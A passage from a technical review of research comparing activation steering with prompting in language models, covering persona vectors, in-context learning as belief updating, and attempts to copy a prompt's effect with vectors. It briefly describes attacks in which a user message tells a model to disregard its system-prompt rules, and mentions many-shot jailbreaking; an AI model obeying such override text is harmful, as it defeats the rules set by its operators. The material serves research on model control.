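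Hallucination is another candidate for a real difference between steering and prompting. Bas and Novak report that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting. That agrees with the Llama 2 results, in which only the vector had an effect. A plausible reason is that developers train chat models not to make things up, so an instruction to hallucinate works against that training, while a vector may bypass whatever makes the model resist the instruction.

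But hallucination is also the behaviour most easily confused with the effects of damage to the model. If a vector disrupts the model enough to halve the coherence of its answers, the answers will contain false statements whether or not the vector represents a tendency to invent things. A random vector that lowered coherence by the same amount would be a useful control. Another useful test would be a prompt that demonstrates hallucination, with several confidently invented answers before the question, instead of asking for it.

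Instructions and vectors also respond differently to contradiction. Wu and colleagues gave Gemma models 20 rules of the sort found in system prompts, either in writing or through a vector, and then had the user's message tell the model to disregard the system prompt. They scored how well the rule held, again out of 2:

| Model | Rule written before the user's message | Rule written after it | Vector |
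|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

But when Wu and colleagues tried to keep an *AxBench* concept out of the 27-billion-parameter model's answers without such an attack, a written instruction scored higher than the vector, at 1.258 against 1.031. They also found that written rules were less effective in larger models, and suggest that this is because models that are better at following instructions also follow the instruction to ignore the rule.

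This is stronger evidence against equivalence than a difference in average scores. If the vector worked like one more written rule in the context, a message telling the model to ignore its rules should have weakened it about as much as it weakened the written instructions. The vector acts at every word of the answer, so its proper equivalent may be a rule repeated throughout the answer, which no one tested. But constant repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bao and colleagues ran a similar attack, with requests that told the model to avoid the concept, and prompting again held up worst, even though some of their vectors were confined to four prompt tokens.

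Someone could still defend the prompting view, because not every prompt is an instruction. A user can cancel an instruction to write about apple trees more easily than the influence of ten earlier answers about apple trees. The vector may act like those earlier answers, which contain no instruction to cancel. The attacks are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that steering is a hidden instruction than against the claim that it resembles some kind of text.

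### What a fair comparison needs

Most of these studies tuned the vector but not the prompt. A fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts. If researchers try ten strengths at five layers, they should also try about 50 prompts, choose the best on one set of questions and report its score on another. The prompts should differ in placement as well as wording, since placement alone can change how the vector compares. In another attack by Wu and colleagues, the user's message contained a long series of exchanges that broke the rule. The vector easily beat a written rule placed before that message, but only equalled one placed after it. Against the direct order to disregard the rules, the written rule had worked better when placed before the user's message.

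The vector needs to be tuned just as carefully. The sweep by Bas and Novak suggests that its best strength varies with the behaviour, and its best layer may vary too. Testing at one fixed setting can therefore make steering look incapable of something it does well at another setting.

Researchers also need to compare the methods at settings that degrade the answers equally. A vector has a coefficient, so they can vary it and plot how strongly the concept appears against how much the answers deteriorate. An instruction has no coefficient, but a series of wordings from "mention it in passing" to "mention it in every sentence" would give a rough curve. To learn about mechanism, researchers should also compare results on individual questions, because two methods with the same average may succeed on different ones. If no prompt reproduced the vector's particular successes and failures, that would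 be better evidence of a difference than any gap between averages.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, come closest to this design. They tested 23 methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, varied the strength of each adjustable method, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. They included two kinds of prompt, a fixed template and a short text that a language model wrote for each concept. In both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the model-written prompt without also causing more side effects. Side effects generally increased with steering strength.

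Some vectors did have a larger raw effect than the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised measures of side effects. Perhaps no prompt could match this result, or perhaps a more forceful one could, since Yang and colleagues tested a single moderate prompt while varying the strength of the vectors. They also applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, which is about halfway up Gemma-2-9B but more than three-quarters of the way up the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. In the smaller model, vectors trained by Wu and colleagues scored lower at layer 20 (0.606) than at layer 10 (0.756), though on a different list of concepts. The comparison may therefore still favour the prompt, at least for the smaller model.

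## Prompt examples and vectors as two ways of shifting one belief

An experiment that varies the amounts of prompting and steering can show whether more of one makes up for less of the other, which is more informative than comparing the scores of a prompt and a vector. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports such an experiment, with prompts made of examples instead of instructions. Its explanation takes an intermediate position on whether steering is prompting in disguise. In its account, both methods change how strongly the model believes in a concept, but examples supply evidence, while a vector changes the belief the model starts from.

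Language models can pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same, a process called in-context learning. If a prompt contains 50 questions answered as a psychopath might, the model will often answer the next one in the same way. For behaviours that a model rarely shows, the first few examples usually change little. The behaviour then becomes common over a fairly narrow range of example counts, after which further examples hardly matter.

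### Evidence and a starting point

The Bayesian account treats the model as if it were working out what kind of speaker gave the answers. Let c be the concept that the speaker has a certain persona, and c′ the alternative that the speaker doesn't. After the model reads a set of examples x, Bayes' rule gives the odds

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] · [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, before the model is given any examples. The second measures the evidence, or how much more probable the examples are if the speaker has the persona than if the speaker doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of a prior term and an evidence term.

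An ideal reasoner would give every example the same weight, so the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples. Earlier studies of long prompts found that language models learn less from each additional example, roughly following a power law. The evidence term includes this discount.

For the vector, they assumed that the log-odds of c rise in a straight line with the activation's extent along some direction d. Adding m · d then raises the log-odds by m times the squared length of d, whatever the text. They describe steering as a change to the prior because this shift doesn't depend on the text. The complete formula is

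log-odds of c = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here m is the vector's coefficient, and a is the change in log-odds per unit of m. The prior log-odds, b, are negative for a behaviour the model rarely shows. N is the number of examples, γ scales the evidence they provide, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the evidence added by each further example declines. The probability of c is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), so log-odds of zero give a probability of 50%.

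The formula distinguishes vectors from examples but not from prompts in general, though the word "prior" may suggest a deeper contrast. Changing the prior only adds a constant to the log-odds. A fixed piece of text could do the same, as the sentence "You are a psychopath" might at the top of a prompt.

### How many examples is a vector worth?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The formula becomes

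log-odds = m − 4 + √N

Without a vector, the model needs 16 examples to reach 50%. It needs 9 with a coefficient of 1, 4 with a coefficient of 2, and 1 with a coefficient of 3. The first unit of steering therefore replaces seven examples, the second replaces five, and the third replaces three.

The exchange rate also depends on how many examples are already in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of c | With one unit of steering | Extra examples with the same effect |
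|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1 |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 9 |
| 100 | 99.75% | 99.91% | 21 |

The vector adds the same amount to the log-odds in every row. Later examples add less than earlier ones, so it takes more of them to match the vector. In the last row the vector matches 21 examples but barely changes the behaviour, because the probability is already close to 1.

If α were zero, one unit of steering would have the same effect as a/γ examples in a prompt of any length. With α above zero, the number of extra examples needed to match the vector depends on the prompt's length. This rules out a simple version of the extra-words view in which a vector acts like a fixed set of additional examples. But for any single prompt, some number of examples would have about the same effect on the answer as the vector.

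### Five personas and up to 128 examples

The researchers tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used 1,000 questions for each persona, all asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona.

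They built the vectors by contrastive activation addition and added each at the single layer where it worked best, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried 25 numbers of examples and 33 coefficients from −10 to 10. For each number of examples, they averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model.

To test the predictions, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring coefficients and predicted the results from the rest. They also predicted the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

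N* = [−(a · m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the invented example this is (4 − m)². The correlations between predictions and results were:

| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 for the probabilities in Llama-3.1-70B, though that model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. For traits that models show more readily, such as an interest in science, it was 0.87. The formula also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, when the task was to label the sentiment of financial sentences with the usual labels swapped, which took many more examples to learn.

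Near the crossover point, a small change in the coefficient or a few more examples can change behaviour greatly, even if the log-odds change smoothly. For example, a rise in log-odds from −2 to 2 takes the probability from 12% to 88%. The researchers connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of behaviour that training was meant to suppress.

The formula has only four fitted numbers for 725 averages per persona and model, so the good fit isn't due to a very flexible formula. But a correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach here than it sounds, because many of the results lie close to 0 or 1, and most S-shaped formulas that rise with both the coefficient and the number of examples would correlate well with them. The crossover predictions are a harder test. A more direct test of additivity would add a term that lets the vector's effect depend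 on the number of examples, and check whether the predictions improve.

The fits also describe averages, and the researchers acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than the raw data. Tan and colleagues had found that vectors shift the answers to many individual questions in the wrong direction, which an average can hide. Steering had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini.

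### When a large vector cancels the examples

Additivity held only for moderate coefficients. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted pattern held between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. The researchers fitted the formula to 29 of the 33 coefficients, presumably leaving out ±5 and ±10.

With larger coefficients, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. The formula instead predicts that a large positive vector and many examples should together make the persona nearly certain. Because "Yes" fits the persona for only half the statements, a model whose answers didn't depend on the statements would score 50%. At this strength, the vector cancels the effect of the examples. The researchers suggest that it pushes the activations outside the region where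 the straight-line assumption holds. Normalisation probably contributes too, because it leaves little of the original activation when the added vector is very long.

### A shared belief or only a shared answer

The balanced questions rule out the explanation that the vector merely makes certain output words more likely. In the simplified model by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a given coefficient also shifts log-odds by a constant amount, but between output words such as "Yes" and "No" rather than between personas. A fixed push towards "Yes" would help on half of the questions and hurt on the other half. The vector must therefore act through something that depends on the statement's meaning, which favours the concept-level reading.

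But the subtler token-level reading can also explain the result. A vector that makes the model behave as if it had read a description of a psychopath would also make it answer "Yes" to some statements and "No" to others. Such a description could add a constant to the log-odds, so the changing exchange rate between the vector and examples wouldn't be evidence against this reading.

The experiment also does not establish that the vector and the examples act on one internal quantity. The formula equates the probability of an answer that fits the persona with the model's belief in the persona, so the researchers never measured the belief separately from the answer. The vector and the examples could instead act on two separate quantities that each add to the score of the same answer. The Llama 2 tests with system prompts had the same ambiguity.

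In a side experiment, the researchers recomputed the psychopathy vector with up to 128 examples in front of the question. The new vectors' similarity to the original dropped suddenly once the prompt contained an example. This fits poorly with the idea that examples move the activations along the direction that the vector adds, because the new vectors should then have pointed much the same way as the original. The vectors built with examples also steered less well than the original, even after being scaled to the same length. The researchers call this counter-intuitive and don't explain it.

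A follow-up offers better evidence that steering and reading affect related parts of the model. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They used the ratings made without steering to build a map in which related emotions lay close together. They then added vectors for single emotions. Steering towards sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings, and distances on the map predicted such side effects moderately well (correlation of 0.65).

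Steering therefore moved the ratings in combinations similar to those the stories produced. This fits the idea of a shared concept-level representation, though with several linked beliefs instead of the single one in the formula. Bigelow and colleagues also found that vectors made from differences in average activations worked at a single layer, but a direction taken from a probe had to be added across seven layers, because later layers cancelled its effect when it was added at only one.

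Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat prompts and vectors as two ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. They planted traits such as overconfidence in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. During training, they either asked for the trait in the prompt or steered the model towards it, so that training would be less likely to make it a general habit. Both methods reduced the trait afterwards, but so did subtracting a score for the trait from the training reward, which doesn't add text or steer activations. The similar outcomes are therefore weak evidence that prompts and vectors share a mechanism.

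### Sixteen more coin tosses

A vector and a prompt that produce the same answer now may respond differently to what comes next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses, where the correct response to new evidence is easy to calculate. For an observer who starts with no view about the coin, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is

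(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% chance of heads, but the next toss should change the prediction based on two tosses much more than the one based on 40. The researchers therefore separate a belief's content (the current prediction) from its weight (the number of new tosses that would count as much as that prediction).

The vector was the difference between the model's activations on coin-toss records with 75% heads and those with 25% heads. In one condition, it was added only at the last few positions of a 16-toss record, and the model then read 16 new tosses. The table shows what share of the initial difference in predictions remained after the new tosses. An ideal observer would keep about 0.53 of it.

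| Model | Difference due to the vector | Difference due to actual tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | at most 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.29 |

In the two smaller models, new tosses nearly erased the vector's effect. The effect survived an equally long neutral passage about a library, so distance alone doesn't explain the loss. Li and colleagues propose that a model rereads the earlier text whenever it needs an answer, rather than storing how much evidence supports a belief. A vector added briefly leaves no text to reread, so nothing supports its effect when new tosses arrive. The larger Qwen model is an exception, perhaps because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. It also differs from the others in size and generation, so the cause is uncertain.

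The log-odds formula doesn't cover this kind of steering. In the persona experiments, the vector stayed on while the model processed the examples, so the constant shift may reflect the continuing intervention rather than a new starting belief that the model carried forward. The original activation addition method also changes only a few positions, so the formula may not apply to it either.

Li and colleagues also added the coin vector at every position, which is closer to the persona experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, it shifted the log-odds by a constant amount, as the formula predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew as more tosses arrived. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect until the new tosses appeared, and then it sharply reduced the model's response to them. Additivity held in one of the three models in which they could test it.

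They then tried to change directly how firmly the model held a belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses made the model's prediction about as firm as 17 new tosses would warrant. Adding the difference between the activations for 64 and 8 tosses to a short record should have made the prediction firmer, but its firmness stayed at the equivalent of 3 to 5 tosses. The same attempt failed in Qwen3.8-27B. More text could make the prediction firmer when this vector could not, though a vector built in another way might succeed.

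Prompts with the same meaning also differ from one another on this test. Li and colleagues compared a written-out record of 64 tosses with a sentence giving its totals, using cases where the model's estimates from the two prompts matched. After the same 16 new tosses, the two estimates moved by different amounts in five of six models. The estimate based on the totals moved further in four of these models, and the estimate based on the written-out record moved further in the fifth. A model with an added vector may therefore respond to new evidence differently than it does with one prompt, but still much as it does with another.

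## Steering methods designed to reproduce a prompt's effect

In the experiments described so far, researchers built a vector to produce some behaviour and then compared it with a prompt. In two projects from 2026, researchers instead started with a prompt and tried to copy its effect by changing activations. If an intervention designed to copy a prompt could not act like one, ordinary steering vectors would be unlikely to do so by accident. Success would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that such an intervention is possible.

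### The difference an instruction makes

*Steer Like the LLM* measures a prompt's effect as the change in a model's activations at each token. The researchers first had a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, such as to flatter the user. They then ran the model over that same answer with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations. Because both runs contain the same answer, the differences come from the instruction and not from different wording.

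One constant vector could reproduce these differences only if they all had the same direction and length. Their lengths varied greatly in Llama-3.2-3B, where an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The large changes tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. A constant vector therefore can't exactly reproduce this instruction's effect at the layer where the vector is added.

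The researchers also separated the information each layer draws directly from the instruction from what it receives from the layers below. Some layers drew almost nothing from the instruction except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with layers that drew information at many tokens. The researchers compared this pattern with the best layers for steering reported by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in *Persona Vectors* (2025). In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the best layer was the last one that drew heavily on the instruction, or the layer just above it. This suggests that steering works well at middle depth because the prompt has by then delivered most of its effect to the later tokens, so a vector added there can reproduce nearly all of that effect.

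### Letting the strength vary from token to token

The researchers then trained small add-ons, which they call prompt steering replacement models, to predict the differences without access to the instruction. The rule is

h(i) becomes h(i) + c · s(i) · z, where s(i) = max(0, w · h(i) + b)

Here z is a steering vector and c is the usual coefficient. Each behaviour has its own trained z, w and b. With an ordinary constant vector, s(i) is 1 at every token. In a replacement model, s(i) depends on the activation already at that token and can be zero.

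This resembles attention in a prompted run, where a head compares the current activation with a vector computed from the instruction's tokens, and the result determines how much the head takes from the instruction. In the replacement model, w takes the place of that vector.

One version of the model acts at a single layer and another acts at every layer. For tests on personality traits, the researchers combined 20 questions with five wordings of each instruction and sampled ten answers to each combination. They discarded answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the add-ons learned only from cases where the prompt had worked. Some versions learned to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, at the steered layer and all later layers. Others learned only to make the prompted answer more probable, without having to match the activations.

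The scores below, out of 100, show how strongly the answers to new questions expressed the trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers adjusted each coefficient until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. All the vectors in the table except the difference in means come from training to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
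|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Letting the strength vary improved the score by 9 to 25 points with a vector at one layer. It made little difference with vectors at every layer, probably because the model's computation can turn a vector of constant strength in one layer into an effect that varies in later layers.

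The all-layer replacement model scored about the same as the instruction in the two Llama models and 12 points higher in Qwen, whereas an exact copy would have tied with the instruction in all three. The gap in Qwen probably arose because the researchers had removed the prompt's failures from the training data and because the coefficient could be adjusted. The replacement model also scored higher on *AxBench* because it expressed the concept more strongly than the instruction did, so it was not an exact copy there either.

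The method worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing in capitals or adding a title. In Gemma-2-9b, the instruction produced the right format in 85.7% of cases, compared with 47.5% for a single-layer replacement model trained to match the activations and 66.1% for one trained only to make the prompted answers more probable. For several kinds of format instruction, training barely improved the match between activations, which suggests that no single direction captures the instruction's effect. Some of these instructions also contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for "use sections" cannot encode.

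The format results distinguish the claim that steering produces the same output as prompting from the claim that it produces the same internal state. The version that did not use the prompted activations came closer to the prompt's behaviour than the version designed to match them. A vector can therefore produce much the same output as a prompt through a different internal state.

### How close the activations come

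To measure how well each method copied the instruction internally, the researchers compared the change it caused with the change that the instruction caused:

relative error = size of (instruction's change − method's change) / size of instruction's change

An error of 0 would mean the method reproduced the prompted activations exactly, and an error of 1 means it came no closer to them than an unsteered run.

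In Llama-3.2-3B, single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they acted, so at that layer the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than if nobody had steered at all. This can happen even if the vector has the right direction. Suppose an instruction changes one token by 4 units and leaves three others alone. A vector that adds 2 units at every token misses by 2 each time:

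| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction's change | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Vector's change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The relative error is 2/2 = 1. Adding 3 units everywhere would make it about 1.3.

In later layers the errors fell below 1. By layer 26, ten layers above the injection, the changes that a constant vector caused had begun to be large and small at the same tokens as those the instruction caused, so the later layers partly restored the pattern that the vector lacked. At the injection layer, an ordinary constant vector does not put the model into the state that this instruction would have produced, but the two runs become more alike in later layers.

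The replacement model that acted at every layer had the lowest errors. From layer 10 onwards, it came closer to the prompted activations than a different wording of the same instruction did.

Part of this advantage is expected, because the replacement model learned from all five wordings together. If the effects of the wordings scatter independently around a common average, the squared distance between two of them is about twice the squared distance from one of them to the average. A model that had learned only the average would then have an error about 30% lower than that of a reworded instruction. The comparison still shows that the replacement model can copy the effect of "be sycophantic" about as closely as different wordings of it resemble one another. However, the language model was processing an answer already written under the instruction, so the measurements don't show that the two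 methods would stay close if each run generated its own text.

### Similar effects from vectors at right angles

The researchers also compared the sycophancy vectors themselves in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 16, vectors trained to act at that layer alone were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those trained as part of an all-layer method, even though both were trained to match the same prompted answers.

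The explanation is that the two vectors have different amounts of work to do. A vector that acts alone has to supply the entire difference between the prompted and unprompted runs. In an all-layer method, the vectors at lower layers have already supplied most of it, and the vector at layer 16 adds only what is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have two dimensions:

| | Single-layer method | All-layer method |
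|---|---|---|
| Change the instruction makes by layer 16 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Change already made by lower vectors | (0, 0) | (10, −1) |
| Vector needed at layer 16 | (10, 0) | (0, 1) |

The two vectors are orthogonal, but they leave the activation in exactly the same place.

Two all-layer methods, the replacement model and the set of constant vectors, both came close to the prompted activations, but the vectors they added at a given layer had little in common. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that they affect the model differently, at least when vectors are also added at other layers. The vector that an all-layer method adds at layer 16 also doesn't show what the instruction does at that layer. The researchers recommend finding that out by keeping the prompt and replacing one layer's contribution at a time.

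### One altered token in place of two

Replacement models are approximations found by training. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved that under certain conditions a vector can exactly match a prompt's effect on a single attention head in a single layer.

Their argument needs a closer look at how a head works. The head multiplies the activation at the current position by a matrix Q to get a query, q. It multiplies the activation at each available position j by two further matrices, K and V, to get a key, k(j), and a value, v(j). The query and the keys determine how much attention each position receives, and the values determine what it contributes. With n for the length of a key,

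a(j) = exp(q · k(j) / √n)

output = sum of a(j) · v(j) / sum of a(j)

The weights a(j) don't add up to one here, so the formula divides by their sum.

Now suppose that someone appends one prompt token to a text. The head gains one more position with a weight and a value of its own. Alternatively, someone could leave the text alone and add a vector r to the activation of its last token. The theorem gives a condition under which some r produces the same head output as the extra token. There must be a direction z for which

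V · z = 0 and q · (K · z) ≠ 0

Adding a multiple of z to the token then changes how much attention it receives without changing its value.

The construction of r has two parts. Let p be the prompt token's share of the attention that it and the old token receive together. Moving the old token's activation a fraction p of the way towards the prompt token's activation gives it the weighted average of the two values. Adding the right multiple of z then raises its weight to the sum of the two weights:

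r = p · (h(prompt token) − h(old token)) + (a suitable number) · z

The altered token now contributes exactly what the two tokens contributed together.

In a small example where each value is a single number, the old token has weight 2 and value 0, the prompt token has weight 1 and value 6, and the rest of the text has total weight 3 and average value 1.

| | With the prompt token | With the vector instead |
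|---|---|---|
| Old token | weight 2, value 0 | weight 3, value 2 |
| Prompt token | weight 1, value 6 | absent |
| Rest of the text | weight 3, value 1 | weight 3, value 1 |
| Head output | (0 + 6 + 3) / 6 = 1.5 | (6 + 3) / 6 = 1.5 |

Without the prompt token or the vector, the output would be 3/5 = 0.6. The prompt token has a third of the pair's weight, so the vector moves the old token's value from 0 to 2, a third of the way to 6.

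The condition is easy to satisfy. If a model's activations have 4,096 numbers and each head's values have 128, V maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero, and almost any query will respond to at least one of them. A match in one head is also a weak test, because the vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers and has to meet only 129 requirements, 128 for the value and one for the weight.

### When the query changes

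The vector r matches the prompt token for one particular query, but each new word in the text produces a new query. Suppose the model reaches a word to which the prompt token is more relevant, so that the prompt token's weight doubles from 1 to 2. Suppose also that the old token's weight stays at 2 and the steered token's weight stays at 3. The outputs become

with the prompt token: (2 · 0 + 2 · 6 + 3 · 1) / 7 = 15/7 ≈ 2.14

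with the vector: (3 · 2 + 3 · 1) / 6 = 1.5

Increasing attention to the steered token couldn't close this gap. Its value is 2 and the rest of the text's is 1, so the output can never exceed 2. A match would require the steered token to have weight 4 and value 3, but the vector has fixed its value at 2.

Steering and the prompt can still produce the same output after some changes to the query. If the weights of the old token and the prompt token both double, and the steered token's weight doubles with them, both outputs rise to 15/9, or about 1.67. Zhu and Zhu show that the outputs match as long as two ratios stay the same: the prompt token's weight relative to the old token's, and the factor by which steering multiplies the old token's weight. Keeping these ratios fixed rules out at most two directions in which the query can move, so a query of 128 numbers still has at least 126 directions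 available.

This is more limited than it sounds. One requirement is that the prompt token's relevance relative to the old one stays constant, but instructions often matter more at some words than at others. For example, an instruction to convert prices into euros should have little effect until the text mentions a price.

When the query leaves the harmless set, the error is at most a constant times the query's distance from that set. The constant is larger if the tokens' values are far apart, if the keys of the old token and the prompt token differ a lot, or if the vector shifts the key a long way. The error also can't exceed the largest distance between any two original values. For the example above, the more detailed formula behind this bound gives a limit of about 1.56, and the actual error is 0.64.

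### More tokens, more heads, more layers

The theorem extends to prompts with more than one token, and to adding one vector at several positions, but each additional token can introduce another ratio that has to stay the same. If queries have 128 numbers, a prompt of about 128 tokens could leave no direction in which the query can change without breaking the match. A vector could then still match the whole prompt at one query, but a match at any other query would not be guaranteed.

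Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They fitted a vector to reproduce the effect of four prompt tokens, adding it to the last input token and the first three generated tokens, and then moved the query away from the one used for fitting. The error was very small while the query stayed in the predicted harmless set, and it grew as the query moved further away. The error also tended to be larger with longer prompts and more steered positions. The proof leaves out normalisation and the encoding of word order, which the real model uses, so these results are some evidence that the idealised result also applies to real attention.

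Matching every head in a layer is harder, because they all receive the same altered activation. With 32 heads of the size described above, the construction would have to meet 32 × 129 = 4,128 requirements with only 4,096 numbers. These requirements are stricter than necessary, because errors in different heads can cancel when the layer combines their outputs. But a match isn't guaranteed. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which a suitable vector exists for each head separately, but no single vector works for both.

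The theorem also covers only one layer and holds the query and all the tokens' original activations fixed. In a running model, a change in one layer alters the queries, keys and values in every layer above it, and eventually the words the model writes. Zhu and Zhu suggest that one could look for a separate matching vector at each layer, but they do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model or for text it generates freely.

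### Steering one token and then stopping

The theorem led Zhu and Zhu to test whether a steering vector could work if they added it only briefly. A prompt occupies a few positions at the start and then influences everything after it, whereas most steering methods keep adding the vector at every new token. Their method, which they call prefix steering, adds an existing vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stops.

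The experiments used four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text. The vectors came from differences in average activations at the last prompt token, which Ye and colleagues had found to be the best source. The experiments also measured how many general-knowledge questions or maths problems the steered models still answered correctly.

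Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and it usually did less damage to the model's other abilities. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering every token had a stronger effect in some cases.

Bao and colleagues had already shown that adding a vector at four prompt tokens can influence a whole answer, but they trained their vectors specifically for those positions. Zhu and Zhu used ordinary difference-in-means vectors, so their result is more relevant to common steering methods. It suggests that much of such a vector's effect does not depend on continuing to add it.

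Steering fewer positions may require a stronger vector. If an attention head gives two positions a quarter and three-quarters of its attention, adding the vector only at the first requires four times the strength to contribute as much as adding it at both. Zhu and Zhu derived this rule for cases where the vector barely changes the attention weights. Of the strengths they tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one the rule predicted made steering one position most closely match steering 128.

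In the refusal example, a vector at the last prompt token can directly make "Sorry" the first word of the answer, and that word then makes a refusal likely. This can explain the refusal without a lasting internal change. Sinii and colleagues had found something similar in their maths experiments, where typing "To" reproduced most of the benefit of a last-layer vector.

The maths formats are harder to explain this way, because the model must work through a whole solution before giving the final answer. The first words might state the format, but the model can also keep attending to the altered activation, which stays at the last prompt position just as a prompt's activations stay at theirs. The coin-toss experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues fit this explanation, because in the smaller models the effect of a briefly added vector survived an unrelated passage but not new tosses. A worked solution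 is similarly unrelated to whether the answer should be boxed, so the vector's effect could survive it too.

Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the effect persists through the generated words or through a lasting internal state. One test would be to restore the original activation after the first generated word. Another would be to keep the altered activation but force the model to start with the word it would have chosen without steering. If the format survived only in the second test, the vector would be acting much like a prompt token.

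This result is plausible given how they built the format vectors. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token across maths problems with the written format instruction, then subtracted the same average for problems without it. Each vector is therefore the instruction's average effect at one position. They added it back at that same position, so the method is by design close to a partial copy of the prompt.

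### Whether ordinary vectors are copies too

Vectors built without reference to a written instruction need separate evidence, and the available evidence suggests that they partly resemble a prompt's effect. Zhu and Zhu calculated the vector that would best reproduce the effect of a safety instruction on the attention output in OLMo 3 7B. They compared it with an ordinary safety vector made from sets of harmless and harmful texts. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer they evaluated. In their main text they call the two vectors "highly correlated", but in the appendix they describe only "partial directional alignment". The second description is safer because vectors with a positive similarity share a component but may have different effects. The calculated vector also changes with the prompt, the text and the query, while the ordinary vector stays the same.

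In *Steer Like the LLM*, the difference-in-means vector for sycophancy was most similar to the vectors in replacement models trained to match prompted activations. But in the trait tests, difference-in-means vectors scored about 30 to 35 at the prompt's level of coherence, compared with 61 to 75 for single-layer replacement models. These vectors share something with a prompt's effect, but they also leave out much of it or add something that damages the text.

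These methods do not fully reproduce how a prompt's effect depends on what the model is reading. If the vector is added at a single earlier position, each head's attention to that position still varies with the query, although the value there is fixed. Adding the vector at every position removes even this dependence. This may be why steering one token does less damage to other abilities. On an unrelated question, a head can give little attention to one altered token, but a vector added everywhere affects every position it reads from. Measuring the attention that the altered token receives during such questions would test this explanation.

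Conditional instructions would better test whether a constant vector can reproduce a prompt's effect. Researchers could write an instruction that applies only to certain words, such as the one about converting prices, and build a vector from its average effect. They could then compare where the instruction and the vector change later activations in a new text. If later layers concentrated the vector's effect on the prices, as they partly did with sycophancy, the vector would behave like the instruction despite being constant. If the effect stayed spread over the whole text, the resemblance would be limited to instructions that apply everywhere. Neither group reports such a test.

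## Whether any prompt could produce the steered state

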